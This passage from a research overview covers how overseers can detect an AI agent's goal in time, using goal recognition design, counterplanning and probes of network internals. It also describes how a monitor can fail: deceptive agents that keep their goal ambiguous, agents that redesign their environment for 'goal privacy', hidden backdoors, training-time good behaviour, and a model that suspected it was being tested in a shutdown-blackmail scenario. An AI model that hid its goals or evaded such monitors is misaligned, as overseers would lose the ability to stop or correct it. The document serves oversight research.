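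On standard planning problems, the gains were smaller than in the airport. In a set of grid problems, the average WCD was 10.1 for optimal agents under full observation. Two steps of slack raised it to 12.1, missing sensors alone raised it to 13.9, and noisy sensors plus two steps of slack raised it to 18.0. A single step of slack made no difference, presumably because wasted moves on a grid come in pairs, one away and one back.

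Keren and colleagues then allowed up to four changes to each problem, without lengthening the shortest plans. Under full observation, this lowered the WCD in 82% of the grid problems, but only by 1.29 steps on average. In a set of intrusion detection problems, removing actions never helped, but adding sensors where some were missing lowered the WCD in 71% of those problems, by an average of 1.73 steps.

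### The time that remains

WCD measures how far the agent has gone when its goal becomes clear, but an overseer needs to know how far the agent still has to go at that point. That remaining distance can be short even when WCD is low.

As an illustration, take an open grid on which an agent starts at (0, 0). A harmless goal is at (−3, 4) and a bad goal at (3, 4). Each move takes the agent one square up, down, left or right, the overseer sees every move, and the shortest plan for either goal takes 7 moves. Let s be the slack. After n moves the agent is at some square (x, y), and its behaviour still fits both goals if

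n + |x + 3| + |y − 4| ≤ 7 + s and n + |x − 3| + |y − 4| ≤ 7 + s

The agent can satisfy both conditions for longest if it ends up at (0, 4), three moves from each goal. Both conditions then become n + 3 ≤ 7 + s, so the WCD is 4 + s when s is even. The last column of the table gives the fewest moves that can remain between the move that reveals the bad goal and the agent's arrival there.

| Slack | WCD | Fewest moves left |
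|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 |

With no slack, the agent walks up to (0, 4) and turns right. That fifth move rules out the harmless goal, with two moves left before the agent reaches the bad one. If the agent takes the same route with a slack of 4, after six moves it is at (2, 4), next to the bad goal. It could still turn round and reach the harmless goal in five more moves, for a total of 11, which is exactly the limit. The harmless goal is ruled out only on the seventh move, when the agent reaches the bad goal.

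A different path sets the WCD at 8. On that path the agent wastes four moves on its way to (0, 4), and the overseer still has two moves left when it turns right. So the most dangerous agent is the one that goes directly to the bad goal, not the one that stays ambiguous for longest, in an environment where harmless agents are so often inefficient that the overseer can't infer the agent's goal from its route.

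WCD can also stay the same while the overseer's position improves. If both goals move outwards, to (−10, 4) and (10, 4), the WCD without slack is still 4, but the overseer has nine moves left instead of two. The overseer can act in time only if the moves left exceed the time needed to evaluate the goal and halt the agent. In the original grid, an overseer that needs one move to do both would always be in time if the agents had no slack, but not if they had a slack of 2. If the point of no return comes before arrival, the overseer has even less time.

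Experiments on *counterplanning*, the task of blocking an opponent from reaching its goal, show that waiting to be certain of the goal can leave too little time to act. In the reactive method of *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks* (2018), the observer first infers the opponent's goal and then plans how to block it. Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Counterplanning*, noticed that by then the opponent is often too close to its goal for any plan to work. In their example, a police patrol has to stop a fugitive who may leave the city by bus, train or plane. If the patrol stands still until it knows which, it may not reach the right station in time.

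In their alternative, the patrol moves before the fugitive's goal is clear, heading for a position that is close, on average, to the places where it might have to block the fugitive. They tested both methods on 100 random problems in each of four domains, always against an opponent that followed an optimal plan.

| Domain | Share stopped by waiting | Share stopped by moving early |
|---|---|---|
| Police control | 0.3 | 0.5 |
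| Painting blocks that a robot is stacking | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Disrupting a Mars rover | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Competing to hire graduates | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Even an observer that moved at random until it had a plan did at least as well as one that waited. For an overseer of an AI agent, moving early could mean preparing to shut the agent down while its goal is still unclear, so that stopping it later takes less time.

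Pozanco and colleagues also describe a way to act without learning the goal. If all the goals that are still possible depend on the same thing, such as a bridge that every route crosses, the observer can remove it. But in their problems, the observer wants to prevent every candidate goal. An overseer's candidates usually include a harmless goal, so removing the bridge would stop harmless agents too.

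### Agents that hide their goal

Most of this work assumes that the agent doesn't know or care that anyone is watching. This setting is called keyhole recognition, and the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) found that the vast majority of plan recognition methods were designed for it. WCD also covers an agent that deliberately picks the most ambiguous legal plan, because it is a maximum over all legal plans. This holds as long as the agent's plan stays within the slack.

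Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015) studied such an agent in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*. In what they call bounded deception, every agent takes an optimal route except those heading for one particular goal. These agents have a budget of extra moves, which they use to follow an optimal route to a different goal for as long as they can. A larger budget can never lower the WCD, because it adds legal plans without removing any. In the experiments, WCD rose steadily with the budget in all four domains, and it rose further when every agent had the budget, not only the deceptive ones.

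The two-goal grid shows why the second case is worse for an overseer. Suppose agents heading for the harmless goal always take a shortest route, while an agent heading for the bad goal can waste up to b moves. The deceptive agent can walk up and then b/2 squares to the left before it has to turn back, so it stays ambiguous for 4 + b/2 moves, which is 5 with a budget of 2 and 6 with a budget of 4. Its first step to the right of the middle line gives it away, because no shortest route to the harmless goal goes there, and it still has at least two moves to go, whatever its budget. In the earlier table, the overseer lost those two moves of warning because the harmless agents could waste moves too.

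An overseer can therefore gain time by working with harmless agents that are predictably efficient, or by requiring harmless agents to be so. If it applies this standard to harmless agents that sometimes act inefficiently, it will stop many of them unnecessarily.

All these results depend on the agent's slack being limited. In the same grid, if every agent has a slack of 6, even an agent that reaches the bad goal could still be planning to turn round and go to the harmless one. With a budget of 6, a deceptive agent can go to the harmless goal first, as if it had finished its task, and then go to the bad one. A patient agent without a deadline might have far more slack. An overseer can impose a limit, such as a maximum number of moves per task, but it has to keep watching until the agent reaches that limit.

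The tools for revealing goals can also be used to hide them. Keren and colleagues note that an agent could use them to find the route that keeps its goal ambiguous for longest. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) treats "goal privacy", changing an environment so that observers *can't* recognise goals, as another objective for the same kind of redesign. An agent with permission to alter its own working environment might be able to hide its goals from its overseer in this way. None of the calculations above represent an agent that adapts to the overseer's policy, which requires game theory. Such an agent's best strategy may be to imitate a harmless agent completely.

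### Chance, learned behaviour and unlisted goals

In the basic setting, every action has one certain outcome. If actions can fail, a step to the right might be an accident, so the observer can't rule out a goal as quickly. Keren and colleagues describe an extension to such environments that replaces the maximum cost before the goal becomes clear with the maximum *expected* cost. This is a weaker guarantee for an overseer, because an expected value of 5 moves could mean 2 moves in nine runs out of ten and 32 in the tenth.

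Real agents also differ from optimal ones in ways that a fixed amount of slack describes badly. For example, people tend to overvalue immediate rewards. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) replace the set of legal plans with a model of how the agent behaves, which can be a neural network trained on human decisions. They simulate the agent's route to each goal and count how many initial actions all the routes share.

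Repeating this for every possible change to the environment is slow, so they trained a second network to predict the WCD and used its predictions to choose the changes. They tested the method on grids and on a cooking game, where the goal is the recipe the player is preparing. Experiments with human participants confirmed that the method can produce environments in which people's goals are easier to recognise. However, the resulting WCD is a maximum only over the behaviour that the model predicts, so the goal of an agent that departs from the model could stay ambiguous for longer.

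Other methods do not need a hand-written description of the environment. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) trains one policy for each candidate goal in a simulator, then compares the observed actions with each policy and outputs a probability for each goal. The system can work directly from images or from the positions of a robot's joints. Training a separate policy for every goal is a burden when the list of goals changes. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses policies that take the goal as an input, so one policy can serve many goals. A trained AI agent might still pursue a goal in a way that resembles none of the recogniser's policies.

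Language-model agents that write software or browse the web are harder still, because nobody can list all the legal plans for such a task or work out the optimal one. Neither slack nor WCD therefore has an exact value. Gusmão and colleagues used language models as the observers in their experiments, and the plans came from a standard planning benchmark.

Every method so far also needs someone to supply a list of candidate goals. The developers of the maze runner, for example, would have had to think of "anything yellow" as a separate goal before a recogniser could consider it. The list can change over time. In *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (2025), the recogniser has to adapt as new sets of goals arrive, but someone still has to supply them.

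If the true goal is missing from the list, a recogniser that always picks the best candidate will give a wrong answer. One that checks for legal plans may find that the agent's moves fit no listed goal, which an overseer can use as an alarm. The overseer can list only goals it knows to be harmless and halt any agent whose moves no longer fit a legal plan for one of them. It then needs no list of bad goals, much like the version of Colognese's proposal that stops an agent whenever it can't evaluate an objective as good. In the two-goal grid, this rule halts the agent at exactly the revealing moves in the table, so with a slack of 4 it still halts the agent too late.

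## Reading the target from inside the agent

An overseer that can inspect the agent's internals might be able to identify the target before the agent's moves reveal it, since a planner such as Colognese's has its target from the start.

### Why the information should be there

Suppose two agents stand at the same junction in a maze. They see the same walls and objects and know the routes equally well, but one turns left towards the star and the other turns right towards the gem. Since they know the same things about the maze, something else inside them must explain the difference. This is the internal target information, which each agent uses to tell which actions lead to its target.

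The agent needs this information before it reaches the target, so an overseer with full access to the agent's internals could in principle read it in time to intervene.

This argument shows at most that the information exists. The overseer must also locate it, perhaps among billions of numbers, and work out what outcome it favours. An overseer might find the neurons that decide which way the agent turns but not know what they represent. Or it might train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from a network's activations, and get the correct answer "gem" without learning which activations matter. The search can also fail altogether. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that whoever trains a model can insert some behaviours that no efficient inspection will find, even with a complete description of the model.

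The information that determines an agent's target can exist without the agent representing the target. For example, a robot that always keeps its left hand on the wall will find the exit of many mazes, although nothing inside it represents an exit. An overseer who read this rule would still have to simulate it in the maze to learn where the robot would end up.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within some acceptable set of states, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. But success at a task does not guarantee that there is much to read inside the agent, because the result holds even for a doorstop, which has only one internal state and whose "beliefs" therefore never change.

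### The thermostat

Colognese's simplest example is a neural network that keeps a room at a target temperature T\*. (Here T stands for temperature, not for the target set.) The input is the current temperature T. Two hidden units, which are intermediate values between input and output, compare it with the target:

h₁ = ReLU(T\* − T) and h₂ = ReLU(T − T\*)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so h₁ measures how much too cold the room is and h₂ how much too hot. The thermostat turns on the radiator if h₁ ≥ h₂ and the air conditioning otherwise.

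Each unit multiplies its input by a weight and adds a constant, called a bias. If the target is 20°C, h₁ has a weight of −1 and a bias of 20, and h₂ has a weight of 1 and a bias of −20. An overseer who looked at the biases would see the target directly. Changing them to 18 and −18 would make the thermostat keep the room at 18°C.

However, a network with different weights and biases can behave identically. Suppose we multiply the weights and biases of both hidden units by a positive number α, and the weights from the hidden units to the outputs by 1/α. The two changes cancel out because ReLU(αx) = α ReLU(x). The table compares the original network with a version in which α = 3 and the biases are 60 and −60.

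| Temperature | Original h₁, h₂ | Rescaled h₁, h₂ | Action of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17°C | 3, 0 | 9, 0 | radiator |
| 20°C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | radiator |
| 23°C | 0, 3 | 0, 9 | air conditioning |

No weight or bias in the rescaled network equals 20. The overseer can recover the target by dividing a bias by the size of its weight (60/3), but only if it understands the network well enough to know which numbers to divide.

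A single unit can also be misleading. Suppose the first bias is 18 and the second is still −20. The thermostat still switches at 20°C, because both units are zero between 18 and 20 and it chooses the radiator in a tie. The first unit alone would suggest a target of 18, where it falls to zero. If the biases are 20 and −18 instead, the thermostat switches at 19, where the two units are equal.

The target is therefore a property of the whole calculation that leads from temperature to action. An overseer can find it by running that calculation on different temperatures and noting where the action changes, without waiting for the room to warm up. For a thermostat, this is the same as testing the whole device, but in a more complex agent the overseer could test only the part that evaluates outcomes.

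### The maze planner

In the maze planner, that part is the value function V, which is the negative of the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances from the mouse to the star. A small network can calculate this with four hidden units, because the distance is a sum of two absolute values and |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Its inputs are the coordinates of the mouse, the star and the gem. All its weights are 1, −1 or 0, and those on the gem's coordinates are all 0, so an overseer who read through the weights would not find any location in them.

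The star's location is an input and changes from maze to maze. *High-level interpretability*, a research agenda for detecting an AI's objectives, calls this runtime information and predicts that it will be easier to detect than fixed information. The rule that the target is the star, not the gem, is fixed and stored in the weights. An overseer needs the rule as well as the location, because knowing where the star is in one maze isn't enough to predict what the agent will look for in the next.

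The overseer can find the rule by searching for the inputs that give the highest V. Suppose a 5 by 5 grid has the star at (4, 3) and the gem at (1, 4), and the overseer calculates V with the mouse on each of the 25 squares. The highest score is 0, at (4, 3), and the gem's square scores −4. So far, the target could be the star or just that square. If the overseer moves the star to (2, 2) in the inputs and searches again, the best square is (2, 2). Moving the gem changes nothing. The overseer can therefore conclude that the target is the star before the real mouse moves.

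To do this, the overseer has to find the value function within the larger network, recognise that its output is a score, and know what the inputs represent so that it can set them. Colognese expects the first two to be the hardest. The search would also be harder for an agent in the real world, where there are far too many possible inputs to try. A search for the highest score might even end at an input that describes an impossible world.

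### Changing the target

An overseer that can do all this can also redirect the agent instead of stopping it. It can change the planner's target by swapping the weights for the star's coordinates with those for the gem's. Or it can leave the evaluation unchanged and alter its inputs. For example, adding 2 degrees to the thermostat's temperature reading has the same effect as lowering its target by 2 degrees.

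The essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* turns this into a general proposal called retargeting the search. Developers would find the AI's internal concept of what they want, such as "what the user intends", find the process it uses to search for plans, and point that process at the concept. This assumes the AI has a suitable concept and a search process that works for many different goals. The essay accepts that developers would still have to choose the right target, and that the method isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

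Critics in the discussion below the essay doubted that the search process would be so general. A chess program is fast because it has shortcuts for judging which positions are likely to win. If its goal changed to having as many pawns as possible, most of those shortcuts would be useless. A defender of the proposal replied that other shortcuts depend only on the environment. In a maze, straight-line distance is a helpful guide whatever the destination. An agent could easily have both kinds, in which case retargeting would work but make the agent somewhat less competent.

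Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, achieved a partial version of this with a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to cheese. Changing a single activation often sent the mouse to a chosen place in the maze, but this did not work for some places.

### Seeking or avoiding

An agent that wants the gem has to keep track of where the gem is, but so does an agent that wants to avoid it. *High-level interpretability* checks which objects a maze network keeps track of, and acknowledges that this method can't tell the two apart. The paper's example of an AI that plans to remove its own off switch has the same problem. Such an AI would need to know where the switch is and what guards it, but an AI taking care not to damage the switch might need to know this too.

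The philosopher Chalmers (2025) makes the point more generally in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the complete thought is not enough either, because an AI that represents a war may believe the war has happened or may have it as a goal. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

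There is a formal version of this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. They define the opposite planner, −p, as the one that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. It follows that

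(−p)(−R) = p(R)

An agent that maximises R behaves the same in every situation as one that minimises −R. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help tell them apart, because the two explanations are about equally complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring human preferences from behaviour, but an overseer could make the corresponding mistake inside the maze planner. Suppose the network calculates the distance to the star, without the minus sign, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest result. An overseer who assumed that the planner picks the highest result would conclude that the mouse wants to get as far from the star as possible.

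Unlike an observer of behaviour, this overseer can also check how the planner uses the score. Once it finds the step that picks the lowest number, it doesn't need to know which description is correct, because both imply that the mouse will go to the star.

If the overseer can't find that step, it can experiment. Chalmers distinguishes the information that an internal state carries from the use the system makes of it, and recommends interventions as a check. For example, the overseer could edit the agent's internal representation to place the gem to the agent's left, then run the agent in a simulation. An agent that seeks the gem should turn left, and one that avoids it should turn right. This works only if the agent reacts to the edited representation as it would to a real gem.

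### Agents that hide their final goal

A deceptive agent may be pursuing a temporary goal when the overseer looks. In the toy example from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the agent wants to reach corner B but goes to corner A in the first two of its five runs, which are the training runs. An overseer who checked the agent's target during the first run would find A, as the trainers intended, and miss that the agent wants B. A probe that learned to predict outcomes from the agent's internals during training would make the same mistake, because every outcome in its data would be A.

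If the agent works out its strategy afresh, B must still appear in the calculation, since going to A first is worthwhile only because it leads to more visits to B. An overseer who found the function that scores the whole five-run plan could search for the plan it scores highest, which would end at B every time.

But the agent may not repeat the calculation. It could have decided earlier to behave well until training ends, and now be following that policy. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a neural network would hold in its activations, from inactive ones, which it would store in its weights. If B is only in the weights, a record of the activations from the first run will not include it.

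Colognese suggests watching for a change in the target instead. If the agent pursues A and B with the same mechanism, an overseer who knows where that mechanism stores its current target could raise an alarm when the target switches. In the toy example, the switch comes at the start of the third run, when the trainers can no longer modify the agent. The alarm would help only if the overseer could still shut the agent down in time.

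### Targets without a fixed place

The thermostat's target depends on two biases, but in a trained network the information about the target may be much more scattered. Mini and colleagues identified eleven groups of activations that track the cheese, and saw signs of others. An overseer who finds some of the target information therefore can't assume they have found it all, or that editing one copy will change the agent's behaviour.

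The information may also change form during a run. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that probes located the goal more accurately before a language model reasoned about its next move than afterwards.

Colognese expects scattered information to be concentrated enough for the agent's action-selection mechanism to use it. That seems right, but the overseer may not be able to read the information in the form the agent uses. A probe that reads the entire network removes the need to know where to look, but it brings back the problem of finding training examples in which the agent's target is known.

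Some targets don't exist until the run is under way, because an agent that breaks a task into smaller problems sets itself a new goal for each one. An intermediate goal can be dangerous even when the overall goal is harmless, as with the coffee-fetching robot, so the overseer has to keep reading the agent's targets while it works.

### Whether there is a definite goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese might want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not run if it could eat the cheese only later. We can always describe a goal in more detail, and they see no general way to decide which description is correct. A goal can also depend on facts outside the agent, as when a mouse searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something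 yellow. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a particular model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

They also ran a small experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. One possible reason is that, as in the thermostat example, very different weights can implement the same function. This result is evidence against reading a target straight from the weights, but it has little bearing on the method used on the maze planner, which tests what the weights calculate.

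The objection about descriptions is harder to dismiss, but an overseer may not need a single correct description. Virgo and colleagues agree that the observer supplies the goal. For instance, someone has to decide that a good thermostat keeps the room between 19°C and 25°C. But they add that the patterns that let an observer interpret a system as having a goal are real features of that system.

An overseer can use its own preferences to decide how much detail it needs. Suppose it only wants to stop the mouse from eating a poisoned piece of cheese. If the mouse will go to that piece whether it wants cheese or any food, the overseer doesn't have to determine which it wants. If the maze also contains bread, the two descriptions of what the mouse wants may predict different behaviour, and the overseer can add bread to the inputs of the value function and see which description scores higher.

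The mouse that seeks "something yellow" is also manageable if the overseer knows what is yellow in the maze. Chalmers similarly proposes describing AI systems' internal states in terms that don't depend on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". The overseer then has to combine what it reads inside the agent with what it knows about the agent's surroundings.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather place agents in realistic simulations and observe what they do. This avoids having to define a goal, but the overseer again relies on behaviour, which a deceptive agent can control.

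## Experiments that looked for a goal in an agent's internals

Since 2023, researchers have looked for goals inside trained networks, at first in small maze solvers and later in language models. Most used probes, so their results depend on what a probe's score means.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers run a network on many inputs and save the activations from one part of the network. They label each set of activations with the fact they want to read, such as the square the cheese is on. Then they fit a small model that predicts the label from the activations, and test it on examples it was not trained on.

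The simplest kind of probe is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a hypothetical network with three neurons. A researcher averages its activations over many inputs about cats and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35), which can serve as the weights. Activations of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) then score 0.86, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08, so the first input is more likely to be about cats.

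A high score shows that this kind of probe can extract the fact from the activations, but not that the network uses it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a linear probe could detect from a language model's activations whether a task needed an external tool, even when the model then failed to act on that information. An overseer who used the probe to predict the model's next action would have been wrong in those cases.

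A low score isn't proof of absence either, because the information may be there in a form that the probe can't read.

### Probes in three maze networks

In 2023, Colognese and Jose trained probes on three networks of the same design. Each network receives an image of the whole maze and chooses the mouse's next move. Langosco and colleagues trained one network that steers the mouse to the cheese and another that steers it to the top-right corner. The third network is untrained and has random weights.

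Only the cheese seeker needs to track the cheese. Colognese and Jose therefore predicted that the cheese's position would be easiest to read from that network, particularly in its middle and later layers. They had no method for finding the action-selection mechanism itself, so they relied on the layers working in sequence, with perception probably coming first and the choice of a move later.

One type of probe tested whether the cheese was in each small region of the image, so guessing would score 0.5. As predicted, it scored higher on the cheese seeker than on the other two networks in the middle and later layers. It also scored above 0.5 on the random network, probably because the layers preserve much of the image's layout and shortcut connections carry the original image forward. Without the random network as a control, it would have been easy to mistake this leftover image information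 for a goal.

Colognese and Jose then gave the cheese seeker mazes that contained both cheese and a red gem. The results fitted a rough pattern in which early layers picked out simple features such as paths, middle layers the positions of objects, and later layers more abstract features such as "go left". Probes on the middle and later layers could read the positions of the cheese and the mouse well, but they read the gem's position only about as well as probes on the random network did.

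Part of this difference came from the images, since the gem was harder than the cheese for a probe to find even in the input. But the mouse was even harder to find in the input, and a probe could still find it easily in the later layers.

### A shutdown rule based on the first move

Colognese and Jose turned these results into a simple oversight method. The network makes one move in a maze, the overseer saves the image and the activations, and the maze resets. After 1,500 repetitions, the overseer trains probes for the cheese and the gem. If the gem's score is higher, the overseer shuts the network down. In their demonstration the cheese scored higher, so they let the network run. They observed that the method also worked to some extent with a yellow star in place of the gem.

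This rule gives an answer before the mouse has gone more than one step in any maze. But the demonstration used a network that seeks the cheese, so it shows that the rule can avoid a false alarm but doesn't show that it can detect a gem seeker. Because the gem is harder to read from the image, a gem seeker might score higher on the cheese than on the gem. Comparing each score with that of a random network would be fairer.

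As in goal recognition, the overseer also has to know the candidate targets in advance, because someone must train a probe for each one. The rule gives the same result whether the agent seeks the cheese or avoids it.

The method failed completely on the top-right corner. All three networks encoded the corner's location, so the scores couldn't identify the one that was heading for it. This failure is serious because going to the corner was the only goal in the experiment that a network had really learned by mistake, while the gem was a stand-in for a bad goal. During training, the cheese had always been in or near that corner.

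### Why a probe's score is not mutual information

Colognese and Jose originally treated probe scores as a proxy for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They added a correction after a reader pointed out that this was wrong.

The reason is the data processing inequality: processing data can't add information about where the data came from. Let X be the cheese's position, M the image of the maze and A the activations of some layer. The network calculates A from M alone, so

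I(X; A) ≤ I(X; M)

where I is mutual information. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on any of 16 squares. The image shows which one, and so provides all 4 bits of information about the position. No layer can contain more than 4 bits, however much the network has learned about cheese.

A probe's score can nevertheless rise from one layer to the next, as it did for the mouse. The score rises because the *usable* information increases, meaning that a given kind of probe can extract the fact more easily. A scan of a handwritten letter contains everything that a typed copy does, but a simple search program will find a name only in the typed copy. The score therefore depends on the probe as well as the network, so two probes can score differently on the same activations.

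### Testing whether the network uses the information

Editing a network's activations can show whether the network uses the information that a probe can read from them. Mini and colleagues did this with a network trained to move a mouse through mazes where the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

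About halfway through, this network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Eleven of these channels are the cheese-tracking groups of activations mentioned earlier. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in those eleven with activations from another maze, then checked the mouse's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Over 200 mazes, that move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly, though not only, through the position of the cheese.

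To measure how well such edits could steer the mouse to a chosen square, they calculated the average probability of each move along the direct route there. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit. They cite this as evidence that other activations also track the cheese's location.

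Even so, to predict where the mouse will go, an overseer would need to know when the network pursues the cheese as well as where it locates it. The mouse sometimes ignored an edited activation, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Its choice depended partly on how far the cheese was from the corner and from the junction. A simple formula using these two distances predicted the choice correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

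### A language model on a grid

These maze networks have a few million parameters and only solve mazes. Arghal and colleagues applied similar methods to GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model with about 20 billion parameters. The model receives a whole grid as text, one symbol per square, and has to reach a goal square one move at a time. They used square grids with sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, and six wall densities ranging from an open room to a maze. For each combination, they generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

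The model made more mistakes on larger and denser grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than following a habit such as moving right. But it was drawn to useless objects. When the grid contained a key but no door to unlock, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When one of two equally short routes had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. An overseer who saw only these moves might have concluded that the model's goal was to collect keys.

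Arghal and colleagues saved the model's activations just before it started to reason about its move. A probe then used these activations and the coordinates of one square to predict whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Repeating this for every square produces a map. The table gives their results for a linear probe and a small two-layer network. The last column shows how often the goal was in the square that the two-layer probe rated most likely to hold it.

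| Side of grid | Squares correct, linear probe | Squares correct, two-layer probe | Goal located exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20.3% | 72.4% | 80% |
| 9 | 28.7% | 69.4% | 52% |
| 11 | 31.6% | 74.7% | 37% |
| 13 | 27.6% | 70.7% | 40% |
| 15 | 39.1% | 69.0% | 20% |

An overseer with only a linear probe would have concluded that the model encoded little information about its surroundings. On the largest grid, 20% is far better than a random guess among 225 squares, and the probe's best guess was less than two squares from the goal on average. But on that grid the probe also labelled about a dozen squares as the goal for every real goal square.

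**Explaining mistakes.** Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in nearly open grids. They conclude that many apparent failures come from mistaken beliefs about the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. An overseer who treated every detour as evidence of a different target would therefore raise many false alarms, stopping agents that were only mistaken about the grid.

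The figure of 57.9% probably overstates how well the decoded maps capture the model's beliefs. If they captured those beliefs well, they should predict the model's moves better than the real grid does. They did slightly worse, predicting 82.5% of moves compared with 87% for the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps explained more moves than the real grid did, but that test is easier to pass because more moves count as right.

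Another probe was meant to read the model's plan by predicting its next ten moves. It predicted them all at once, so that later predictions couldn't rely on earlier ones. The best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations saved before reasoning and 66.5% from activations saved after reasoning, compared with 25% by chance.

The probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of runs, using activations from before the model began reasoning, whereas guessing each move at random would succeed in about 0.1%. This baseline is too low because an agent crossing a grid often moves in the same direction several times in a row, so a probe that detected only the rough direction of the goal could easily beat it. The evidence that the model holds a plan several moves long is therefore weaker than the evidence that its next move can be read from its activations.

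Reasoning had the opposite effect on the map. The probe correctly identified 75% of squares before reasoning and 60% afterwards, and it found 83% of goal squares before and 56% afterwards. This is convenient for an overseer, because the earlier reading is more informative about the target and leaves more time to act.

The study has two limitations. First, Arghal and colleagues changed the model's moves only when they edited the activations in every layer together, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map did not change the moves. Mini and colleagues showed that their agent uses the information where they found it, but Arghal and colleagues have not yet shown this. Second, the prompt specified which square was the goal, and the probes were trained on the same labels. A probe trained this way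 can find a target that somebody assigned to the agent, but may miss one that the agent acquired on its own.

### Goals without a location

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studies language models that write programs in several steps, each with its own sub-goal. It tests, among other things, whether a sub-goal appears inside the model before the model starts to carry it out. The study identified a set of attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) whose output encodes the upcoming sub-goal.

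That output could also trigger the same sub-goal in a different programming language, where the model has to write different text to achieve it. The heads therefore encode something more general than the next few words. This result is stronger evidence than a probe score alone because it shows the encoding can affect what the model does.

A lightweight probe then turned the heads' output into an ordinary-language description of the sub-goal. With such a description, an overseer could do without the fixed list of candidates that the cheese-and-gem rule needed. The readouts also gave information about a misaligned model's intentions, although the heads had been found in coding tasks.

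*Ulterior Motives* (2026) examines continuous-thought models, which reason in vectors instead of words and so leave no written reasoning for an overseer to check. In some cases where the final answer was acceptable, the early vectors resembled those that lead to misaligned answers, and the later ones moved back towards normal. The paper calls this "plan then suppress", but that explanation is still a hypothesis. If it is right, an overseer who inspects only the end of the reasoning will miss the clearest evidence.

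### Tools that turn activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general method, developed at Anthropic, for describing activations in words. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

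Nobody has to label examples or choose what to look for. But the training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, so a text could in principle contain false details and still help with reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods.

They used the tool in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It refused, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations did. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the tool detected such suspicions more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model rarely expressed them in most of these tests. Such a suspicion is a belief rather than a goal, but it matters to an overseer because a deceptively aligned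 agent needs to distinguish tests from real use.

The Jacobian lens, a tool that takes less compute, reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers with a single linear calculation per layer. It uses averages over many positions in text, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the result. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that largely discards the noisy positions and filters out spurious words. In their preliminary tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

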